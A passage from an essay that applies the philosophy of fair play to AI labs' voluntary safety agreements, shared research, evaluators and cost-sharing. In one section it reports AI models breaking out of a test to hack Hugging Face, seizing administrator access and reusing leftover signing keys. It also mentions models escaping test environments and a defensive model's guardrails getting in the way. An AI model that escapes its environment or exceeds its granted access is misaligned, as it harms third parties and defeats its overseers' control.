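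| Company | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Seoul commitments | EU Code (August 2025) | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | All | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | All | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
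| Nvidia | No | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | All | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column, so the industry has no single group whose members could accuse everyone outside it of free riding. Anyone who complains about a non-contributor has to say which agreement they mean.

### What members must do for one another

On Tosi's account, a scheme's rules determine what each participant owes. Most of the rules in these agreements concern how a company manages its own models. The Accord's four layers do not require a lab to show its auditor's report to its rivals, so a lab could comply with all four and share nothing.

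A lab can still contribute by looking after its own models, because restraint can be a contribution, just as giving up resources can. If a lab holds back a profitable model because of bad audit results, it loses sales and helps protect the whole industry's reputation. But Verweij's point about by-products applies when an audit costs a lab less than the lawsuits it prevents.

It is also unclear whether the Accord's rules are complete. Zuckerberg and Amodei both told reporters that the Accord was "a start". But the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the companies later set common standards at their regular meetings, those standards would be better evidence of a scheme than the Accord is.

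The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) comes closer to requiring a contribution to a common pool. Its signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress-test results. Google and Meta could use such a repository without contributing to it. In Simmons's terms, it would be a readily available benefit, and its rule would specify what users should give in return.

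The Call's other promises are looser. In the developers' section, which Government.nl gives in full, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could interpret that in almost any way it liked. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

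Embedded evaluators could assure each lab that the others are complying, which all these agreements need. In Tosi's lifeboat example, each passenger will follow the rules only if assured that the others will too. A lab cannot observe what its rivals do internally, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

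In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf rejects the comparison because the government places supervisors in banks and backs them with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the labs paid them as well as their own engineers, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were judging, but if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at those companies. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

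This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to discipline a lab, but rivals mainly need to know whether the lab is keeping its word. They would learn something if the lab threw its evaluators out, even without a report. Pay is still a problem, because an evaluator who hopes for a job may write a lenient report. Rivals would have more reason to trust the reports if evaluators were paid from a common fund and no lab could withdraw its money after unfavorable findings.

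### Whether companies do what they sign

The chemical industry's experience suggests that joining a safety agreement should not be treated as contributing to it. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. They argue that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

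The finding shows that a list of members can be a poor guide to who bears the burden. It does not show that joining made companies dirtier, since they might have improved even more slowly outside the programme. A chemical company that never joined but cleaned up its plants quickly did more for the industry's reputation than a member that only put the logo on its letterhead. Similarly, Amazon's absence from both of the 2026 agreements and xAI's signature on the Accord do not settle whether either company contributes.

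AI companies have a mixed record on their earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on commitments made since 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

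These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a lab with excellent but secret server security would score badly. The security results therefore probably understate how secure the labs are. Even so, rivals have little assurance that a lab is keeping a promise if outsiders cannot check it.

The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published such policies. That month the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, graded eight companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. Some companies' policies let them relax a safeguard if rivals do not match it, so publishing a framework does not guarantee that a lab will keep its safeguards under pressure.

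It is too early to judge compliance with the Accord, but the run-up to it was not encouraging. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face and that the company had ignored them. But Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models got beyond their test environments. Such disclosures help every other lab that runs similar tests, though they embarrass the lab that makes them.

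If Rawls were right that nearly everyone must cooperate, this record would rule out a scheme. On Simmons's view it does not, and a smaller group that publishes its findings and delays risky releases could have a claim on others even while some signatories do nothing. Only the companies that did this work would have that claim.

### Who writes the terms

Critics of these agreements suspect that leading companies write norms that suit themselves. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a White House state dinner the week before. He then drafted it, according to the reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown, and the Accord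 does not include one.

Karpf makes the same charge against Amodei. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which would like governments to require the testing and auditing it already does. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was also winning the race it proposed to slow.

The burden could fall unfairly on small labs, leaving them, in Tosi's terms, shooting at a smaller hoop. An internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee cost money even if a company has only one model. Suppose they cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

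The best reply is that a rule can be limited to labs whose models are dangerous. The Accord refers to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the safety chapter of the EU Code covers only the most capable ones. A start-up that builds a frontier model has probably already spent far more than $10 million on computing power. Larger labs could also reduce the burden by sharing their computers for safety tests, which Felstead lists as one way that pooling resources could support smaller labs.

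Open-weight labs have a different complaint. They let anyone download their models' weights, and they cannot then monitor how people use the copies or recall them. A duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model would in effect ban open-weight release. The Paris Call seems to allow for this problem. The developers promise to be able to shut down only operations "within their control", and the text mentions both the benefits of open-weight development and the danger that people will strip out a model's safeguards. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, signed it. Their signatures count against the claim that closed labs designed the terms to destroy the competition, though they do not prove that the terms are fair to every open-weight lab.

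The charge of unfairness is hardest to answer when it comes from foreign labs, especially Chinese ones. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese lab could fairly say that it doesn't owe cooperation to a scheme designed in part to keep it behind. It would still benefit if the scheme prevented a catastrophe. But Rawls required a scheme to be both mutually beneficial and just, and a rule that preserved the labs' current ranking would be hard to justify to those at the bottom.

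Whether a slowdown would keep the leading lab ahead depends on its design. If every lab had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would stay in front. If the limit applied only to models more capable than any yet released, the followers could catch up while the leader waited, and the leader would bear most of the burden. The second design is much easier to defend as a fair scheme, though a leader would be less likely to propose it.

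A rule can be fair even if a company gains from it. An airline with well-maintained planes gains when a regulator grounds badly maintained ones, but that doesn't make the maintenance rules unfair. Some critics of regulation also welcome companies writing their own standards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". Still, self-interest is a good reason to look closely at what a rule requires, especially when the rule comes from a handful of chief executives and smaller labs did not help to write it.

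### Whether competitors may lawfully cooperate

Competition law raises a further doubt about the terms, because an agreement among rivals to hold back may look much like a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

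Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that most joint safety work might well survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty discourages companies from attempting it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring more scrutiny.

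A joint pause is the difficult case. Under one proposal, a lab whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and they would all stop developing models of that type until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act exists to prevent.

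He suggests several remedies. Congress could amend a statute that protects joint research, but excludes agreements to restrict output, to cover pauses tied to specific dangers. It could also create an exemption like the one that has let companies share information about cyber threats since 2015. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act faster by restoring and updating the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

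Others think that the companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman gave this view some support when he said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Amodei's claim is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest, since he says only that *some* forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help.

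Both sides have a point, because the agreements cover different things. A lab needs no exemption from competition law to publish its own test results, host evaluators or delay its own model, so it can't use that law as an excuse for refusing. But a lab whose lawyers advise it to stay out of a joint pause is not free riding merely because it follows their advice. It could show good faith by slowing down on its own, though it would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

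Heath's sporting examples help distinguish a fair pause from a cartel. A pause would be more like the ban on steroids than like an agreement to keep prices high if it began when a test found a specific danger, ended when the labs had fixed that danger, and remained open to outside review. Felstead sets much the same conditions for a legal exemption. He wants the process to be transparent, time-limited and reviewable.

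### Labs that nobody consulted

According to Stan, Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. They at least heard the proposal. A lab in Shenzhen or Seoul that had no part in the discussions is closer to the people on Nozick's list, who are assigned a day without being consulted.

Such a lab is not a member of the Accord, but fair play can bind non-members too. Train passengers owe the fare although nobody consulted them about it, and Jones owes a share of the work on the well although he angrily rejected the plan. They owe these things because they take a benefit that comes with known terms, and the terms are reasonable for someone in their position. Consulting people is one way to make terms reasonable, though not the only way, and rule-makers who don't consult them have more to prove.

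The agreements differ greatly by this standard. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information only with each other, so outsiders get no direct benefit from it and owe nothing for it. Outsiders do share in whatever public trust the Accord creates, but they cannot easily decline this benefit, and it is unclear what the six signatories could demand in return. The Paris Call comes closest to an open offer. The Prime Minister of Canada describes it as still open to new endorsements, and any lab could join in publishing its findings.

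Suppose the repository exists and an unconsulted lab downloads tests from it to check its own models. The signatories could reasonably ask the lab to add its own non-sensitive results, because they follow the same rule. They could not demand that it set up a board committee or slow down its research, since those burdens belong to other agreements. On Simmons's view, a lab that used nothing from the repository would owe the signatories nothing, though Klosko or Arneson might disagree if the shared tests had protected it from a disaster.

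Open refusal is also different from quiet evasion. In public, Meta rejected the EU Code in 2025 and gave its reasons, and Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown. Meta has therefore objected in advance, as Rawls required, though he also expected objectors to avoid the benefits. Meta's rivals cannot accuse it of breaking its word on either matter. To accuse it of unfairness, they would have to show what benefits it took from the schemes it refused to join.

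### Evidence that a scheme exists

There is a reasonable case that the labs that test each other's models, disclose their failures and publish what they find now form a small cooperative scheme. The case for an industry-wide scheme is weak, because the agreements have different members, most of their rules cover each company's internal practices, and nobody yet knows whether the companies will keep the newest commitments.

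By the end of January 2027, the Accord's deadlines will provide some evidence of who is contributing, but hiring an auditor is easier than acting on a bad report. A signatory would provide stronger evidence by delaying a valuable model and disclosing that it did so because an auditor objected. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the Accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the committee published a list of the companies that had missed their deadlines, outsiders would no longer have to guess who was contributing.

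The Paris repository would be an even better test. It would be a form of advertising if the signatories filled it with flattering results and old software, but if they deposited tests that their own models had failed, each would be making a real sacrifice to give its rivals something useful. Researchers could also repeat King and Lenox's comparison, using a measure such as the share of new models for which a lab publishes the results of dangerous-capability tests, to see whether signatories improved faster than companies that had stayed out.

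How the labs treat one another would also be evidence of whether they form a real scheme. Members of such a scheme tend to notice when someone stops contributing and to feel entitled to complain. If a signatory stopped hosting evaluators and the others said nothing, they probably never regarded hosting evaluators as something they owed each other.

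## What non-contributing labs gain, and whether it was freely given

Members of even a genuine scheme have no claim on a lab that gains nothing from it. In the invented example of five labs, each unit of safety work was worth 0.4 units to every lab, but nobody knows the real figure. Evidence of a gain is easiest to gather for published research, since anyone can count papers and see whose methods other labs use.

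### Who publishes safety research

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts what nine companies have published on preventing extreme risks from AI. The count includes studies of what happens inside a model and tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out both work on making models more capable and the reports companies issue with each new model.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
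|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 publications, or about 90%. This count weights minor papers and breakthroughs equally, so it is only a rough guide to who bears the burden.

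A company that scores zero may still contribute something. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release their models' weights, which lets outside researchers examine the models directly, and DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found nothing similar at xAI, nor any programme to fund or mentor outside safety researchers. On this evidence, xAI is the clearest non-contributor of the nine, at least in research, although it signed the White House Accord.

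Much of the research that labs can use comes from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from a selection of leading companies and universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities published 438 and the companies 255. A lab that uses a university's paper may owe the university something, but it does not owe its rivals for work they didn't do. Company papers may still be more useful to a rival, because they concentrate on testing models and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend.

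The best-known method to have spread between labs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017. Anthropic later developed a version in which a model judges answers against written principles, and OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this family of methods as still central to frontier systems. Anthropic, which has the most publications in the table, did not exist in 2017, so it too started out with a method that others had paid for.

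However, this example would be a weak basis for a complaint of unfairness. The method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so labs had good commercial reasons to develop it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects competition to produce plenty of research of this kind. Customers notice when a model invents facts, and a lab that fixes the problem wins business. They are much less likely to reward a lab for preventing a rare catastrophe, so he expects labs to do too little research on preventing one. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

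Research on catastrophic risks poses a problem for anyone accusing a lab of free riding. The people who do it have the best claim to have made a sacrifice, but its benefit to other labs is the hardest to demonstrate because it consists of disasters that did not happen.

The sacrifice may also be small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and says investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful. This is a rough estimate in an opinion column, but if it is anywhere near right, a non-contributor saves little by staying out.

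### Research that labs keep to themselves

Labs do not publish everything they learn about safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Calvin French-Owen wrote that year, just after leaving OpenAI, that much of its safety work went unpublished.

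Labs that don't publish their safety research aren't always being selfish. A small improvement may not be worth the time it takes to write a paper, and a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model. But a lab might also hold back a good method so it can advertise its own model as the safest, or hide a bad result that would frighten customers.

The table does not show how much the labs withhold. Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 publications in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which would fit growing secrecy, but its 7 publications in the first five months of 2026 are a faster pace than in any of those years. Whatever the amount, a rival owes nothing for research it never sees, and a lab cannot claim credit as a contributor for a method it keeps as a selling point.

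### Who pays for tests and evaluators

Governments and charities often pay for evaluation infrastructure. The British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models. Trout traces the testing of models for dangerous abilities to work by Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the non-profit METR. He traces the study of how to control useful but untrustworthy models to Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, another non-profit.

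Some labs also fund outside research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, partly for work on testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute created. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000 per researcher. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies.

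British taxpayers paid for Inspect, so a lab that downloads it owes its rivals nothing for it. A lab that pays tax in Britain could say it has already paid for the software. Although a lab in California or Shenzhen could not say this, the British government chose to give the software to everyone. Charitable donors also want labs, especially careless ones, to use the tests they fund.

Rival labs provide access to their models. Evaluators learn their trade by working on real models, and a lab that lets them in risks having them find something embarrassing. Suppose an evaluator needs six weeks to test the first lab's model but only two weeks for the fifth's, because the earlier labs helped to work out the method. The fifth lab saves four weeks through the others' efforts, but only by letting the evaluator in, and by then it is probably contributing as well. A lab that keeps evaluators out gains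 much less from their experience, apart from any tests they release and any scandals they prevent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Public trust is the hardest of the three goods to measure, though its loss can be easier to see. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had lowered their guardrails for the test. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), the attack prompted new calls for curbs on "the technology", which other companies also sell.

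Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents exploited a flaw to take control of a machine, then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test on the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

OpenAI is a contributor by most measures. It ranks third in the table of publications, and the attack happened during a test of how dangerous its models were. If other labs lost customers because of the attack, then non-contributors were harmed by a contributor's safety work. An estimate of what they gain from such work has to subtract these losses.

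The episode also produced information that every lab could use. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened, and OpenAI promised to publish a technical report "for everyone". A non-contributor could use such a report to secure its test systems without admitting to a failure of its own.

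Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American lab, but the model's guardrails got in the way. It then used an open model from Z.ai, which has no publications in the table. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", in a statement quoted by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company's business depends on openness, and attackers can also download Z.ai's model. Still, it would be odd to say that Z.ai only takes from others, since its model helped to stop an attack by a contributing lab's model.

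### How one company's accident affects the others

The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett use the term "reputation commons" for the reputation companies share when outsiders cannot judge them separately. Companies can also suffer together because punishing them all is simpler. For example, the American government could not tell which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

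Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this effect in the chemical industry by looking at how an accident at one company changed the share prices of others in the same line of business. Before the Bhopal gas leak, an average accident cut the other companies' share prices by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the loss grew to about 1.1%, then became negligible once the industry set up its Responsible Care programme.

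The programme worked by containing the damage from accidents at its members' plants. When a member had an accident, other companies suffered less than before, and Barnett and King found no sign that fellow members were better protected than companies that had never joined. This is very direct evidence that non-members benefited from a programme they did not pay for.

It is less clear that the programme made anyone safer. King and Lenox had already found no evidence that members cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members, and weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. Barnett and King suggest that the programme may have worked through communication, since members told local officials and residents more about their plants and responded quickly after accidents. Being open with neighbours is a contribution, but if that was all the members did, non-members benefited from better public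 relations rather than safer factories.

The nuclear industry is a more troubling example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant owners realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Trout describes how the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. They protected the industry's reputation by keeping such information from the public. No AI lab could owe its rivals help with a scheme like this, because it is unjust to hide dangers from the people exposed to them.

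How far AI companies share a reputation probably depends on the customer. Trout thinks people who use chatbots every day can judge their ordinary reliability fairly well, but a business finds it much harder to foresee what will happen when it uses an AI system widely. A bank that cannot evaluate a model may fall back on its impression of the industry. That impression may not be very good, since Trout also mentions general public pessimism about AI, citing a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. So the labs may benefit less from shared trust than from the absence, so far, of a backlash strong enough to shut them down.

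Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argue that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, one that depends on the worst performer. If this is true of AI, a reckless lab will eventually destroy the industry's good name and lose the benefit of it. The lab with the most to gain is a careful free rider, which is safe enough to avoid a scandal but leaves the shared work to others.

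### Safety methods as gifts

Some contributors say they want their rivals to use what they publish. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and tries to set an example that others will feel pressure to match. Part of this pressure comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

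This is a serious difficulty for the charge of free riding, because a rival that adopts a published method has done what the publisher hoped. In 1959 Volvo let other carmakers use its design for the three-point seat belt, and nobody thinks they wronged Volvo by fitting it. Arneson, too, would call the method a gift, because the publisher could have withheld it. The publishing lab may also gain something in return, though not from its rivals, if its responsible practices attract talented staff.

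One answer is that a lab can benefit from contributing and still lose overall. A company that spends $50 million on research and gets recruits worth $20 million in return has still borne a burden of $30 million. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission. But he is describing his own company's sacrifices and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how large they were or how much of the money came back.

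A gift is still a gift even if it required a great sacrifice. Amodei hopes that other labs will match Anthropic's practices, but hoping for this does not make it a condition. Someone who brings a cake to the office may hope that colleagues will do the same, and may be disappointed if they don't, but the colleagues owe nothing. It would be different if everyone had agreed to take turns.

A lab that wanted a claim on its rivals could attach conditions to what it publishes. For example, it could offer a method free to any company that released its own test results, which would make the method part of an open offer of the kind Tosi describes. But a careless lab might refuse the conditions and go without the method, so a lab that cares most about preventing accidents has a good reason to attach none. It then has to accept that users owe it nothing for the method itself.

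### Restraint as a shared burden

Withholding a product is different from sharing a research result. Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. If this prevented a wave of attacks, other labs unavoidably benefited, because their own computers were safer and they avoided a scandal that might have hurt them all. They also had a chance to sell to customers who wanted to buy Mythos.

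Anthropic could not keep these benefits from particular rivals, so Arneson's reason for treating published methods as gifts does not apply. A lab that publishes a method still has it after a rival copies it, but a lab that delays a model can permanently lose customers to a rival that uses the time to release a similar one. Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's methods, but he presumably does not want them to use its delays to get ahead.

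The gift objection therefore succeeds against most claims based on published results but fails against claims based on restraint. This helps the defender of fair play only to a limited extent, because restraint creates a duty for others only if it belongs to a shared scheme, and few of the labs' agreements require members to hold anything back for one another. If a lab delays a model on its own initiative, other labs do not act unfairly by going ahead, just as drivers do not act unfairly by overtaking, at the speed limit, someone who chooses to go slowly.

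Restraint can also benefit the lab that practices it, in which case Verweij's point about by-products applies. A lab that holds back a dangerous model may avoid lawsuits, and a reputation for having models too powerful to sell may help it with investors.

A lab that publishes a report on its own accident gives other labs useful information, but it also makes a sacrifice by accepting the bad publicity. A rival that reads the report and hides its own accidents learns from the first lab's honesty and looks safer by comparison. If labs had a rule that each must report such accidents, this rival would clearly be a free rider, because it would benefit from the others' reports while avoiding the embarrassment of publishing its own.

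### Copying a model's outputs

In 2026 Anthropic alleged that rivals had copied its models' outputs on a large scale. In this technique, known as distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The developer gets some of the strong model's abilities for much less than they cost to create.

If the allegation is true, this is closer to theft than to free riding. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, so a company that does so breaks the conditions on which it got access.

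The difference affects who can complain. Other labs that publish safety research have no special claim against the copier, because the copier broke Anthropic's terms, not theirs. Anthropic would have the same complaint even if it had never published a safety paper and the industry had no cooperative scheme. It can also close the copier's accounts or go to court, but a lab can do neither when a rival adopts a method it has published.

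The copier also mainly gains the ability to write code or solve problems, which is not one of the shared safety goods, and the original model's safeguards may not transfer with that ability. A rival could reply that AI companies trained their own models on the work of many authors who never gave permission. That may make Anthropic's complaint less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether the rival does its share of safety work.

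The two charges are separate, because a lab may be guilty of only one. A company could pay for every answer it uses, respect every contract and still leave all the shared safety work to others. Another could copy a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms while publishing good safety research of its own.

### Evidence of a net gain

Cullity's first condition suggests measuring a non-contributor's gain by asking whether the lab would be better off, even after paying its share, than if the contributors had done no shared safety work. Suppose a lab saves $30 million by using contributors' methods and makes another $20 million from customers who trust the industry, but loses $10 million when a contributor's test goes wrong. It gains $40 million, so if its fair share would cost $25 million, it meets the condition. If the failed test had cost it $30 million instead, it would have gained only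 $20 million and would not meet the condition.

For research, investigators could start by listing the safety methods in each lab's technical reports that came from elsewhere. Engineers could then estimate what each method would have cost to develop independently. They would have to leave out methods from universities and charities, and probably those that other labs gave away without conditions, which might leave quite a short list.

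To estimate the benefit from trust, economists could repeat Barnett and King's study by measuring how other AI companies' shares moved when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The largest listed developers earn most of their money outside AI, so the effect might be hard to detect. Contract renewals would be a more sensitive measure. It would also help to know what hospitals and banks ask for when they choose a model. A non-contributor may gain a great deal from its rivals' reputation if these customers ask only whether "AI" is safe, but it gains little if they demand each lab's own test results.

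Recruitment offers another way to check what labs lose by not contributing. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract good researchers, non-contributors should have to pay more to hire people of the same quality. The extra pay would reduce what they gain by leaving safety work to others, but it wouldn't settle what they owe contributors, since the money goes to the researchers.

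## How much is owed, and whether the duty lapses when rivals do not comply

A lab that clearly gains from its rivals' safety work still needs to know how much it owes. The $25 million share in the last example was an assumption, and the principle of fair play does not supply a real figure. The members of a scheme have to work out what counts as a contribution, how to divide the cost, and whether anyone's share changes when a rival refuses to contribute.

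### What a lab can contribute

A lab can pay into a fund for outside research, publish research of its own, let evaluators test its unreleased models, report its accidents, or hold back a product. These contributions are hard to compare. A grant is a known sum, but a two-month delay might barely affect a lab or might drive away its best customers, and often only the lab knows which. Without an agreed way to value contributions, each lab will be tempted to overrate whatever it finds easiest to give.

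Labs could agree on a few required contributions that nobody can replace with money and leave the rest to choice. Incident reports should be required, because other labs cannot learn from a payment what went wrong inside a company. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that fair play binds corporations as well as people. He also argues that fairness and the duty to rescue together require each person to do a fair share of the world's rescue work, with some discretion about which efforts to join. A lab might likewise choose between funding a university team and lending engineers to a shared test. Tosi objects when members substitute contributions of their own choosing, but he could accept this arrangement if the scheme's rules offered the choice.

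### Dividing the cost

Suppose five labs are considering a shared testing programme that costs 100 units. It is worth 100 to Lab A, 50 to B, 25 to C, 15 to D and 10 to E, for a total of 200. The table shows four ways to divide the cost. The last two columns assume that B has the highest revenue and that E, though small, has the most dangerous model.

| Lab | Benefit | Equal shares | Half of benefit | By revenue | By risk created |
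|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

Equal shares leave D worse off by 5 and E by 10, which violates the limit on cost shares that helped to answer Nozick. If each lab pays half of what the programme is worth to it, the labs cover the whole cost and each is better off.

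Shares of this kind are easy to justify but hard to calculate. Nobody outside Lab A knows that the programme is worth 100 to it, and A saves money by claiming that it is worth 40. The labs could instead set shares by revenue, which is much easier to check, and a rich lab can usually spare the money. But B would then pay 60 for something worth 50 to it, perhaps because most of its revenue comes from products unrelated to AI. Capping each share at the lab's benefit would prevent this. The labs would still have to estimate benefits, but only roughly, since the cap only has to protect labs that would clearly lose.

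Charging by risk seems fair because it is reasonable to ask the lab that creates the most danger to pay the most to control it. This reason is separate from fair play, which cannot justify charging Lab E 40 for a benefit of 10. In an example from Finley, a city pollutes its own air and that of a neighbouring city, then sets up a scheme to reduce the pollution. The neighbouring city benefits but owes nothing towards the scheme, because the first city is only making up for a harm it did to its neighbour. Similarly, a lab cannot bill its rivals for making its own model safe.

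This suggests dividing the cost into two parts. If 40 of the 100 units would be spent controlling dangers specific to E's model, E should pay those 40 however much it benefits, as part of its duty not to endanger people. The labs can then divide the other 60 in proportion to benefit, so that A pays 30, B 15, C 7.5, D 4.5 and E 3. E pays 43 in total, but it owes only 3 of that to the other labs as a matter of fair play.

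### When one lab refuses to pay

Suppose the labs agree to pay half their benefit, and E then refuses to pay its 5 units. The other four can cover the gap by paying about 53% of their benefit instead of 50%, which raises A's share from 50 units to 52.6. If A refuses instead, the remaining four must pay 100 units for a programme that is worth exactly 100 to them together, so none of them gains anything.

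Arneson gives reasons for treating these refusals differently. He points out that a free rider can harm the other members, who may have to pay more. He also thinks it isn't unfair to enjoy a good without paying when the payment would benefit nobody. If A refuses and the programme cannot go ahead without A, B's payment would be wasted, so B does not owe it. If E refuses, B still owes payment, because the money helps to fund a programme that is worth having.

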